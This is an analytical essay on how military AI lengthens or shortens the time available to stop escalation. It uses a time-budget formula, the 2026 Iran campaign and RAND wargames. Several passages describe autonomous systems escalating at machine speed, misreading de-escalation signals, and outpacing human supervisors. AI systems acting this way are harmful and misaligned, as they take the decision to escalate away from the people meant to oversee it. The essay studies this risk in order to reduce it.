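# Time to intervene in fast and slow conflicts involving AI

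## Conflict speeds and how to measure the time for intervention

Confrontations between armed states usually escalate through several steps before they reach their worst point. The interval between steps can last minutes or months, and during it the parties or an outsider may still halt the escalation. The *intervention window* is the time left to prevent the next irreversible step, minus the time an intervention needs to take effect. Artificial intelligence (AI) may lengthen or shorten this window, because armed forces now use it to warn of attacks, recommend targets, steer weapons and advise planners. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to civilisational disaster, says that AI may improve detection and analysis, but that some automation may leave less time for verification and political judgment.

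A step is irreversible when no later decision can undo it. Killing soldiers is irreversible, and launching a ballistic missile usually is too. Other steps only look reversible. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Army, observes that once a belligerent has broken a limit on the fighting, the two sides can seldom restore it without ending the war. A first air raid on a capital therefore counts as irreversible, even though the attacker could stop bombing the next day.

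The gravest steps carry *catastrophic risk*, meaning a risk of nuclear use, war between great powers or comparable mass death. The same calculation applies to a clash between two patrol boats, and small clashes matter both in themselves and for what may follow. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) point out in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller conflicts occurred before or during the most destructive great-power wars of the twentieth century.

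### Escalation and the ways of stopping it

*Escalation* is an increase in the intensity, geographic scope or number of parties of a conflict. A war escalates when one side starts bombing cities, when the fighting spreads to a neighbouring country, or when an ally joins in. Mazarr and colleagues add that the change must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. Thresholds therefore depend on what people believe, and the two sides may disagree about where they lie. In a war over Taiwan, for example, Chinese leaders might find American air strikes on military targets on the mainland more escalatory than attacks on Chinese satellites, or less. The RAND team thinks analysts can usually answer such questions with only limited confidence.

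*Deliberate escalation* occurs when a government knowingly crosses a threshold. Germany did so in the First World War when it introduced poison gas to win battles and when it began unrestricted submarine warfare to try to cripple the British war economy. *Inadvertent escalation* occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. In late 1950 General Douglas MacArthur's forces advanced north through Korea towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, and China entered the war. *Accidental escalation* results from an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities night after night.

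Each form calls for a different intervention. Stopping a government that means to escalate takes a threat or an offer that changes its mind. A government about to blunder needs information before it acts. After an accident, the task is to convince the injured side, before it retaliates, that nobody ordered the attack. In August 1940, about a day passed between the accident and the reprisal. Military AI may make this task harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relays a warning from a 2023 discussion of AI in nuclear command that if a nation's military AI caused an accident and the other side took it for aggression, calming the situation would be exceedingly difficult.

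CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, noted that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without authorisation from policymakers. This is a sound reason to be less worried, but a limited one. Authorised escalation can still be inadvertent, as when leaders in Beijing authorised China's entry into the Korean War and Washington failed to foresee it. The historical record also comes from conflicts in which people approved nearly every large step, so it is weaker evidence about exchanges between automated systems.

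*International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2003), the codebook of the main dataset on crises, defines a foreign policy crisis by three perceptions among a state's top leaders: a threat to basic values, a high probability of military hostilities, and finite time to respond. This time pressure also appears in the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for American officials that draws on more than 15 years of crisis simulations and dialogues with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers.

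*Crisis management* means actions by the parties themselves to keep a confrontation from becoming a war or a larger war. The Quincy Institute adds the assumption that neither side is deliberately seeking military conflict. If one side is, the task becomes ending a war, which takes very different efforts. *Mediation* is help from a third party, accepted by the opponents, in reaching a ceasefire or settlement. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) makes consent a condition of a viable process, so a mediator must first obtain the agreement of both sides, while two governments with a working telephone line can start managing a crisis at once. *De-escalation* is a fall in the intensity, scope or number of parties of a conflict, and it can result from crisis management, mediation or a unilateral decision to hold fire.

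### Three speeds

Talk of "fast" and "slow" wars runs together three things that can vary separately.

*Combat tempo* is how quickly forces find, select and strike targets. Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to assessing the strike the *kill chain*, and a force that completes it in five minutes has a higher tempo than one that needs an hour. The *speed of escalation* is how soon the conflict crosses its next threshold. *Duration* is the time from the first fighting to the last. An army may need only minutes to find and destroy each target, and may do so hundreds of times a day, but the war will still last for months if neither government accepts the other's terms and both can replace their losses.

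A high tempo does not necessarily bring the next escalation threshold closer. A single strike on a nuclear command post, planned over weeks, may have a much greater political effect than a thousand quick strikes on targets that both sides already treat as part of the fighting. But tempo affects escalation in two ways. A fast force can cross an unforeseen threshold before anyone has reviewed the previous strike. And when attacking quickly brings an advantage, each side has a reason to move first. The Quincy Institute warns that the advantages of rapid attack make leaders more willing to take significant risks.

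Some strategists welcome that pressure. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026), at the US National Defense University, argues that AI lets a force filter information, sequence options and commit faster, in ways that narrow an adversary's responses and "compress opportunities for political intervention". This gives commanders an advantage but leaves less time for anyone trying to stop the fighting. Annett grants that faster engagement does not reduce the risk of escalation or the responsibility of those in command.

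Escalation can also happen without any single dramatic act. Mazarr and colleagues distinguish escalation as an event, such as the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, from escalation as a process, in which a series of acts adds up although none looks like a major step on its own. They classify MacArthur's advance to the Yalu as a process. The time to intervene in a process is hard to estimate because no one can tell in advance which step will be decisive, and time may be running out while every daily report describes a small change.

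### Four kinds of military AI

Militaries use AI at different points between danger and response. *Warning systems* search sensor data and reports for signs that an attack is under way or being prepared. For example, Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, a survey of AI and decisions to use force, cite a tool that contractors working with US special forces built to predict Taliban attacks. Systems that watch for missiles have much tighter deadlines, and a false alarm can start a crisis on its own.

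A *decision-support system* is software that sorts information or recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. Israel's use of software to recommend targets in Gaza is the best-known case. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example would be an underwater drone that fires on any vessel its software classes as hostile. Erskine and Miller worry that encounters between autonomous vehicles could cause unintended escalation, and that an automated reply to a cyberattack could start an armed conflict.

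The fourth kind is the *language model used as an adviser*. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce text in reply to questions. Scale AI built one called Defense Llama on a model from Meta, and has promoted it for planning military operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities. Researchers have also tested language models that make the choices themselves instead of advising, in the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

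How much time a person has to intervene depends partly on their role in relation to the machine. Annett distinguishes three arrangements. With a *human in the loop*, a person controls the commitment to act. With a *human on the loop*, the machine initiates action while a person supervises and can intervene. With a *human near the loop*, people keep shaping the goals, framing and thresholds within which the machine works. A supervisor's power to intervene is useful only if the window for intervention is longer than the time the supervisor needs.

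A person can also make a formal decision without weighing the matter. People tend to trust and follow what a computer produces, which psychologists call *automation bias*. There is little research on how it works among soldiers, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that compared West Point cadets with the general public in a target-identification task. An officer who approves a recommendation after ten seconds, when much more time was available, may have contributed very little to the outcome.

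### The time budget

The length of the window follows from a subtraction:

*W* = *T* − (*d* + *i* + *c* + *r* + *e*)

*W* is the intervention window and *T* is the time from the start of the danger to the next irreversible step. The letters in brackets stand for the times people need to detect the danger (*d*), interpret it (*i*), choose a response (*c*), reach the other side (*r*) and have the response take effect (*e*). If *W* is positive, an intervention can work with some time to spare. If *W* is negative, the irreversible step will happen before any intervention can take effect, however good the intervention is.

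*T* starts when the danger arises. People often start counting only when they hear of it, and so leave out *d*, which can be long if the news has to pass up a chain of command where people are punished for reporting problems. According to the Quincy Institute, junior officers and officials in the Chinese system tend to delay or withhold unwelcome reports.

Interpretation means determining whether an event was an attack, an exercise, an accident, or a local commander acting without orders. In simulations, Chinese players began by asking who was to blame, whether it could be an accident, how close it was to Chinese territory or to a major political event, and whether the other side had done more than the stakes seemed to warrant. The answers shape who joins the discussion and how the leadership approaches its opponent, so *i* and *c* overlap in practice. The formula keeps them separate because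 different remedies shorten them. Better sensors and open information help with interpretation, while a rehearsed procedure and a small set of prepared options help with choosing.

To reach the other side, a message has to arrive through a channel that the recipient regards as authoritative, keep its meaning in translation, and get to somebody with the power to act. If a crisis began with a military incident, the Quincy Institute expects that reports on the Chinese side would go from the front-line unit to one of five theatre commands, then to the military's office for international cooperation, and then to the party's foreign affairs commission. The head of that commission's office would probably decide whether President Xi Jinping is told.

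Outsiders most easily underestimate the last term, *e*, because it includes the time the opponent needs to interpret the message, choose an answer and send orders to its own forces. According to the Quincy manual's reading of the evidence, Chinese leaders will not respond until they have agreed on what caused the crisis, what line to take and what outcome they want. American leaders have tended to interpret the resulting silence as hostile, as they did after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of an American EP-3 surveillance plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001. An intervener who allows no time for the other side to deliberate will mistake a delay for a refusal, and may escalate in response.

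Machines can shorten some of these terms almost to nothing. Sensors can report and data links can carry messages in a fraction of a second. But if people are to interpret the danger and choose the response, the whole chain takes at least as long as the fastest competent people need for those two steps, plus any human deliberation that remains on the opponent's side. When *T* is less than this minimum, better sensors and faster links cannot create enough time to intervene. The only remedies are to make *T* longer or to have people decide beforehand, for instance by setting limits on what a weapon may do.

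Two worked cases show the difference. All the numbers are illustrative; none comes from a real incident.

| | Drone exchange | Border crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the next irreversible step (*T*) | 2 minutes | 96 hours |
| Detect (*d*) | 1 minute | 2 hours |
| Interpret (*i*) | 3 minutes | 8 hours |
| Decide (*c*) | 3 minutes | 10 hours |
| Reach the other side (*r*) | 2 minutes | 4 hours |
| Take effect (*e*) | 1 minute | 6 hours |
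| Whole chain | 10 minutes | 30 hours |
| Window (*W*) | −8 minutes | 66 hours |

In the drone exchange, autonomous aircraft from two countries meet over disputed water, and the first lethal shot comes after two minutes. The human chain needs ten minutes, so the window is minus eight minutes. Even if engineers cut detection, communication and execution to zero, interpreting and deciding would still take six minutes, and the window would be minus four. Telling the operators to hurry would not help much either, because they would have to do six minutes' work in two and the quality would suffer. Anything meant to stop this exchange has to be in place before the aircraft take off.

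In the border crisis, two armies face each other after a shooting, and one of them will attack in 96 hours unless something changes. The chain takes 30 hours, which leaves 66, enough for two more attempts at the same pace if the first fails. Great powers managed their Cold War crises over smaller wars in conditions closer to these than to those of the drone exchange. According to Kempkey and colleagues, those wars did not lead to a direct great-power war partly because decision times were measured in hours, the two capitals communicated, there was some slack between the powers and their proxies, and both sides recognized nuclear red lines. They add that the powers sometimes barely succeeded in managing these crises.

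A long war does not fit in the table because it has no single *T*. After one irreversible step, such as an autumn offensive, weeks or months remain before the next. A mediator who misses one opening can prepare for another, which is why the United Nations advises constant engagement. In such a war, willingness is scarcer than time. Governments that still expect to gain more by fighting will let one opening after another go by, even if *T* is a month longer, and the UN says in its guidance that the parties' political will ultimately determines success.

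The table also doesn't show that nobody in a crisis knows *T*. An analyst can at best judge how likely the step is in each hour or month. An event's *hazard* is the chance that it occurs in a given period if it has not yet occurred. Suppose the hazard of an attack is a steady 1 per cent an hour. The chance that no attack has come by the end of a 30-hour chain is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74 per cent. Cutting the chain to 10 hours raises this to about 90 per cent. A faster chain is therefore worth having even when the best guess of *T* already leaves plenty of time. Real hazards are seldom steady, and analysts should raise their estimates when forces mobilise or a deadline approaches.

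Historical records give some help in setting these numbers, but only for slower conflicts. Brecher and Wilkenfeld's codebook includes variables for the time between a state's perception of the trigger and its major response, and for the time until the crisis ended. The current edition of the International Crisis Behavior Project's dataset, *Version 16*, covers 512 international crises and 1,131 crisis actors from 1918 to 2021. Such records can show how long governments have taken to respond, but they do not divide that time into interpreting, deciding and communicating. They also date each crisis by year, month and day, which is precise enough for a border confrontation but too coarse to be useful for a drone exchange.

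In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) studied 300 crises between 1963 and 2019 as a sequence of three acts: a trigger by the challenger, a response by the defender and a counter-response by the challenger. They found some indication that these first stages are the most volatile, because in many cases neither side yet knows how the other will read its actions or where the other's red lines are. In the budget, *i* is therefore longest at this point, while *T* may be shortest.

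### Two errors in the estimate

People measuring the time for intervention often overlook commitments already made. The visible step, the attack at hour 96, may follow almost automatically from an earlier one. In July 1914 Germany's mobilisation plan included sending troops across the Belgian frontier to seize the rail junction at Liège, so an order to mobilise was close to an order to invade. A diplomat who counted the days to the first battle would have overestimated the time left to intervene.

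Public threats and promises can commit leaders as firmly as military timetables. The Quincy Institute uses the term *commitment trap* for the position of leaders who have made threats or demands that would be politically damaging to withdraw. Leaders may put themselves in this position on purpose, since a threat is more credible when backing down would hurt them. Beardsley and colleagues describe this "tying hands" as a standard way of signalling resolve. In the border crisis, suppose that one president has promised on television to attack unless the other army withdraws within 24 hours, and could not survive in office after letting the deadline pass. The guns will still fire at hour 96, but the last free decision falls at hour 24. With a chain of 30 hours, the window is therefore minus six hours (24 − 30) instead of 66 (96 − 30). A sound estimate starts with what each side has already ordered,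 promised or set in motion, and the latest time at which it can call that off.

It is just as easy to overestimate *T* by counting time that the opponent does not believe it has, because *T* depends on when the other side will act, and it acts on its own beliefs. The Quincy Institute finds a "use-it-or-lose-it" logic among some Chinese, who fear that the United States will close off China's options and that doing nothing would therefore turn out worse than resisting or escalating. Mazarr and colleagues likewise list among the causes of escalation the belief that a period of vulnerability is about to begin. If the opponent in the border crisis expects to lose its air bases to a surprise attack at hour 40 and intends to strike before then, the window is at most 10 hours, even if nobody has planned such an attack.

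The same fear can make a precaution look like a provocation. In a crisis over Taiwan, the United States might move aircraft from exposed bases near China to safer ones in the central Pacific. This would give Washington more time, since it would no longer have to use the aircraft quickly or risk losing them. Mazarr and colleagues ask whether Beijing would see the move as a step towards stability or as preparation for war. If Beijing saw it as preparation for war, Washington would have less time to intervene while believing it had more.

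Waiting is also risky because an adversary may take restraint as a sign of weak forces or weak resolve, as Beardsley and colleagues explain, although restraint can also show that a government would keep to a settlement. If a government has 66 hours and spends 40 of them deliberating in silence, its opponent may draw its own conclusion from the silence. Telling the opponent early that a reply is coming, and when, has little downside and makes the opponent less likely to set a shorter deadline.

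## Whether an AI system shortens or lengthens the window

An AI system may lengthen the window by speeding up the people who are trying to stop a conflict, which shrinks the terms in brackets, or shorten it by bringing the next irreversible step closer, which shrinks *T*. In the border crisis of the worked table, the chain took 30 hours and the attack came at hour 96, leaving a window of 66 hours. Suppose software cuts detection from two hours to one and interpretation from eight hours to four. The chain falls to 25 hours and the window grows to 71. Now suppose the attacking army uses similar software to choose its targets and assign its guns, and is ready at hour 80. The window falls to 55 hours, although everybody is working faster. Bringing the attack forward by five hours would be enough to cancel the gain.

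### Faster strikes in the 2026 Iran war

One AI product can both help with detection and recommend attacks. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone video with computer vision. Palantir has since developed it into the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that also recommends attacks. American forces relied on it in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. These counts average one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about 320 a day over the next 37 days.

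Maven gathers reports of enemy positions from radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources, and combines them into a single picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that it also finds the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and drafts a plan of attack, including the direction of approach and the munition. Commanders used to need eight or nine separate systems for this. In late 2024 the military added Anthropic's language model Claude. Commanders could then ask for lists of targets of a given type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, the combined system could go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The US government has since barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons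 and domestic surveillance, and has turned to OpenAI and others.

Automatically updated target lists probably matter most for anyone hoping to intervene. When a military staff needs a day to work out what it has hit and what to hit next, that day also leaves time for a message, a ceasefire offer or second thoughts. If the list updates in minutes, that time is lost unless commanders decide to keep it.

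It is uncertain how much AI contributed to the pace. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, says that the United States had not carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history, and that AI seems to have made it possible. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, described the effort as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. By his comparison, American forces managed about half as much in 2003 without such software. Larger stocks of precise weapons or target lists drawn up before the war may explain part of the increase.

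Officials and critics disagree about whether the speed weakened human review. Cooper said the tools let leaders make better decisions faster than the enemy could react, and the military says officers review every target before a strike. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears that automation bias could make approval a formality. The number of targets doesn't show whether it did. Seven desks staffed round the clock could give 1,000 targets ten minutes each in a day, about 167 hours of work, and staff can check fixed sites before a war begins. RUSI finds that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear.

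On the first day, an American cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and Central Command's preliminary assessment was that American intelligence maps had never recorded its conversion to civilian use. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. RUSI agrees that the fault was human, though it thinks AI tools almost certainly played some part in tracking the target or planning the strike. A faster process does not create mistakes like the one in the maps, which was years old, but it gives people fewer chances to recheck a target before launch.

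These figures measure combat tempo and do not show that the political conflict escalated faster. The White House's count includes 1,500 air defence targets, but once the first had been struck, striking the rest crossed no new threshold. To show faster escalation, one would have to record when each new threshold was crossed, such as a new kind of target being struck or a new country entering the war, and compare the intervals with those in earlier wars. High tempo could shorten the intervals, for instance if a force runs out of military targets within weeks and moves on to power stations.

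### Detecting and interpreting

The strongest argument that military AI can give leaders more time concerns the first stage, when sensor data is collected and read. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) observe in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that modern sensors threaten to overwhelm the people who read them. Software that sorts the data could give leaders nearly current information about an adversary's forces. Without it they would have to guess, and in a crisis people tend to guess the worst. Leaders who can see that no attack is coming can wait. The adversary may also be less likely to try a surprise attack if it knows its preparations are visible.

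AI also adds to what people have to interpret. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, where technology and regional experts worked through a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. One complication was a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials who suspect a fake still have to prove it, and meanwhile the public and Congress may already be demanding a tougher response. Proof does little good if it arrives after those demands have hardened. In the time budget, the video lengthens *i*, and it may shorten *T* by pushing leaders towards commitments they cannot easily withdraw.

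In the workshop, the experts also received intelligence that China had taken people out of part of its decision-making. They then found it hard to tell whether a person or a machine was behind a given Chinese move, and therefore what the move meant. An aggressive manoeuvre might be policy or a software fault. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect officials to lean towards policy, since people generally see others' actions as more coordinated and deliberate than they are.

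Collecting more information can itself hasten the next step in a crisis. *Algorithmic Stability* reports on two crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran in early 2023. Players wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region, partly to learn how their rival used AI. Some worried that the rival would feel obliged to send forces in reply, but the players judged the risk worth taking. CSIS adds that software trained on past patterns would probably classify the extra surveillance as routine, because wars are rare. For the same reason, however, such software will tend to miss real preparations for war.

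### Deciding in fear of a quick defeat

Speed on the battlefield can push leaders far from it to act sooner, as Horowitz and colleagues explain. Autonomous systems react faster than people, so a force that relies on them may win individual engagements and then whole operations before a slower opponent understands what is happening. The opponent's leaders can foresee this, and they fear both losing and falling so far behind that they can no longer tell when defeat is near. If they think that the regime or its control over nuclear weapons is at stake, they have a reason to act while they still can. They might strike first, raise the alert level of their nuclear forces, allow field commanders to fire on their own authority or automate more of the launch procedure. Each of these measures also reduces the time available to the other side.

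In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird describes an imagined war in the Baltic around 2030. NATO sends autonomous swarms against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help drive back a Russian invasion. NATO regards this as conventional warfare, but Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the networks under attack. Moscow might therefore conclude that its deterrent is the real target and consider using nuclear weapons before it loses the ability to. This escalation would be inadvertent, and the speed of the swarms would leave NATO very little time to correct Moscow's impression.

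However, Horowitz and colleagues also argue that better information from sensors gives leaders more time. If automation also helps command networks survive jamming and cyberattack, leaders have less reason to fear that they must give orders now or never. They also suggest that AI may narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces, because the technology comes largely from commercial firms and spreads quickly. A weaker state that could then defend itself with conventional weapons would depend less on nuclear threats.

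The two arguments are compatible, and which one prevails depends on the state. Better sensors and faster weapons mostly reassure the side that has them and frighten the weaker side. Horowitz and colleagues expect governments that doubt the survival of their nuclear arsenals to accept the riskiest automation. Since a crisis can turn violent as soon as one side decides not to wait, a large gain in one side's confidence may not make up for a small loss in the other's. In a footnote, they also warn that automation that gives decision-makers more time when one side adopts it may do harm when both sides use it to react at machine speed. These arguments are based on reasoning about incentives, and nobody has yet been able to compare the two effects in a war between heavily automated great powers.

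Leaders may also spend time deciding how far to trust the AI. When Chivvis and Kavanagh offered their experts a hypothetical assistant that would propose military options and explain the likely consequences, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people around the table. They had to weigh its confidence as they would another adviser's, so the decision took longer. This may have improved the decision, since an assistant that proposes neglected options or criticises the favoured plan can interrupt groupthink. A slower choice is acceptable when *T* is measured in days, but a slow government may lose the initiative and be able only to react.

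The people in this discussion had never used the product, which was imaginary, so it is weak evidence of how an experienced team would behave. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a roundtable in a national security journal, points out that the effects of AI on stability may change as people learn more about the systems. Familiarity would probably reduce the questioning, perhaps too much. One of the Carnegie experts compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and junior analysts may hesitate to contradict it. AI advice also does not always favour haste. National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) found that in a Taiwan Strait game held in December 2023, the AI's recommendations were consistently more reactive and defensive than the choices of the human team, which tried to shape and coerce China's behaviour.

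The Carnegie workshop and the Iran war together suggest that AI can speed up strikes and slow down political deliberation in the same crisis, so that *T* falls while *c* rises. Officers choosing targets use familiar software for a narrow task and can act on its output within minutes. A president deciding whether to widen a war has to weigh an unfamiliar kind of advice and contested evidence, against an opponent whose AI systems nobody in the room understands.

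Forces on the same side may also act at different speeds. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) imagines two allied teams that receive the same surveillance feed. One fires as soon as the system makes a recommendation, and the other waits for a person to review it. Kreps is mainly concerned with wasted fuel and missed targets. But in practice, such an alliance has only as much time to reconsider as its fastest member allows, whatever the more careful members have promised.

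### Getting a message through

A government that wants to calm a war often slows its attacks and hopes the enemy notices. Laird warns that autonomous weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity may treat the lull as an opening and press forward. They may also classify a show of resolve as preparation for an imminent attack. Laird concedes that people often misread such signals too. But a puzzled officer can hold fire and ask headquarters for guidance, while a machine does so only if its designers built in that option.

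A leader who has received the message and agreed to stop must still get new instructions to the machines. If jamming has cut the links, the agreement won't change what the machines do at sea. Automation can help here too. Horowitz and colleagues describe communications networks that repair themselves under attack, and long-endurance uncrewed aircraft that relay messages when satellites fail. They also point out that cutting communications with an uncrewed vehicle carrying nuclear weapons removes some of the routes by which a hacker could take it over, but prevents its owner from recalling it.

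Some players in the CSIS games also feared that attacks on a rival's communications would leave its software working from old data and giving worse advice. Others wanted to disrupt the systems that helped the rival's leaders make decisions, to slow the crisis and give people on both sides a chance to respond. Such an attack might add minutes to *T*, but only if the rival does not take it for the start of a larger one.

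### When two automated forces react to each other

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by more than 9 per cent, mostly within minutes. *Preventing a flash war*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, uses this "flash crash" as a warning for armed forces. In its account, a large sale of futures contracts set off automated trading programs, which rapidly traded the falling contracts among themselves and amplified the decline. Human investors then made it worse by selling. Each sale could make sense for the seller, since holding a falling asset loses money, but together the sales deepened the loss that everyone was trying to avoid.

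Two automated forces could fall into a similar loop. A patrol drone turns towards another to identify it, the second drone's software registers a threat and switches on its targeting radar, the first responds to the radar, and so on. The danger depends on how strongly each side responds as well as how fast. Suppose each response takes five seconds and is 20 per cent stronger than the act that provoked it. If supervisors need three minutes to understand what is happening, they will miss 36 responses, the last about 700 times as strong as the original act (1.2 to the power of 36). If people responded instead, once an hour, three hours would bring three responses and an increase of about 73 per cent. But if each automated response were 10 per cent weaker than the act before it, the exchange would fall to about 2 per cent of its original strength within the same three minutes. Real responses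 vary, and real forces would run out of weapons long before reaching a factor of 700, but the calculation shows why designers should care about the size of an automatic response at least as much as its speed.

War differs from the stock market in several ways. An exchange can halt all trading in a share, but nobody has the authority to halt both sides of a battle, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges. An automatic pause in war would need prior agreement or separate limits on each side. Share prices also recovered most of the sudden fall the same afternoon, whereas deaths are irreversible. These differences make the military case worse, but it is somewhat better in that ships, aircraft and most missiles take minutes or hours to arrive, while trading programs need only exchange electronic orders. Loops lasting seconds are most plausible where no large object has to move,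 as in cyberattack and electronic jamming, or where opposing weapons are already within range of each other.

CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control a battlefield "singularity", and that some Americans use the term "hyperwar". People might then lose control of escalation and find it harder to end a war. These are still hypotheses, since no recorded war has escalated this way and most of the evidence therefore comes from games.

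*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory study by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, is built around the best-known wargame on this question. The game was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all four had AI and autonomous weapons. In the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong said the designers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

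Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation has published a summary of the moves. Japan and the United States held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. Players used such settings to signal resolve, but China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the Americans could not see the point of it. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. The American team said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

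RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially of de-escalation. The sequence of moves suggests that failure to understand the other side's moves did at least as much damage as speed. A blockade by one destroyer unfolds slowly, but it contributed to the crisis because the American players could not work out its purpose. More time might not have helped them if the reasons for it lay in another country's software.

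The two sides also divided roles between people and machines differently. On the Chinese side, machines made many of the decisions and people were often exposed to attack, while the allies mostly left decisions to people and exposed machines instead. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND considered the allies' arrangement less likely to lead to escalation. That arrangement also let China decide when to escalate and left the allies reacting. Armed forces that read this result may feel pressure to let machines make more decisions, even if they would rather not.

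The game is only suggestive evidence. Its course depended on the players, on what they imagined future machines would do, and on a scenario that led them into confrontation. According to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, wargames explore how people decide under stress and do not predict outcomes. Games in which language models play the leaders have since become common, but the causes of escalation are still unclear. League and Dawson (2026) say so in the subtitle of *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* and call for research to find them.

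### Losing machines and losing people

RAND's designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. Wong recalled that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature" and that the game was different afterwards. If governments react less strongly to the loss of machines, uncrewed forces would add to *T*, because leaders would be freer to wait after a clash.

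In wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players responded more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Donald Trump prepared to strike Iranian targets but called off the attack, by his own account ten minutes beforehand. He said that the strike would have killed an estimated 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. It is impossible to know how he would have responded if the aircraft had carried a pilot, and he may have had other reasons for restraint, but his explanation is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's results.

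Losing machines instead of people also makes it easier to start a conflict. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's reading, China's players in the RAND game may have regarded attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk, and those attacks led to the sinking of the submarine. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that replacing soldiers with machines makes an offensive politically easier, so rivals of similar strength will probably fight more small conflicts, each with some chance of growing into a larger war. To illustrate with invented numbers, if uncrewed forces halve the chance that a clash escalates, from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, but triple the number of clashes, the expected number of escalations rises by half. Nobody has reliable values for the real numbers.

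Chivvis and Kavanagh describe an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. People seem to forgive human errors more readily than machine errors. The experiment measured what participants said they would support, and officials in a real crisis would have more to lose. Still, the result suggests that a government that blames its software to calm the injured side may make escalation more likely.

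The drone studies and this experiment are compatible, because the drone studies vary what was lost and the experiment varies who or what was responsible. Together, they suggest that an intervener has the most time when a person shoots down an empty aircraft and the least when an autonomous weapon kills a crew. A navy that sends autonomous weapons to patrol near crewed ships accepts the risk of the second case to protect its own sailors.

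### Who receives the minutes saved

To judge whether an AI system leaves more time to stop a war, an official should ask whether the minutes it saves will be used to give leaders longer to deliberate or to launch the next strike sooner, and whether the opponent knows which. The official cannot judge this from the manufacturer's figure for processing speed.

Whether an AI system shortens or lengthens the window for intervention depends on the orders governing its use. Suppose that software cuts the time a headquarters needs to identify an approaching force from ten minutes to four. If standing orders allow the headquarters to fire as soon as identification is complete, the approaching force has six minutes less to explain that it is lost. If the orders forbid firing before the tenth minute, anyone with the authority to stop the strike has six minutes to do so after the identification. Cooper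 praised tools that let American leaders decide faster than the enemy can react, which suggests that at least some of the time saved in Iran was used to launch the next strike sooner.

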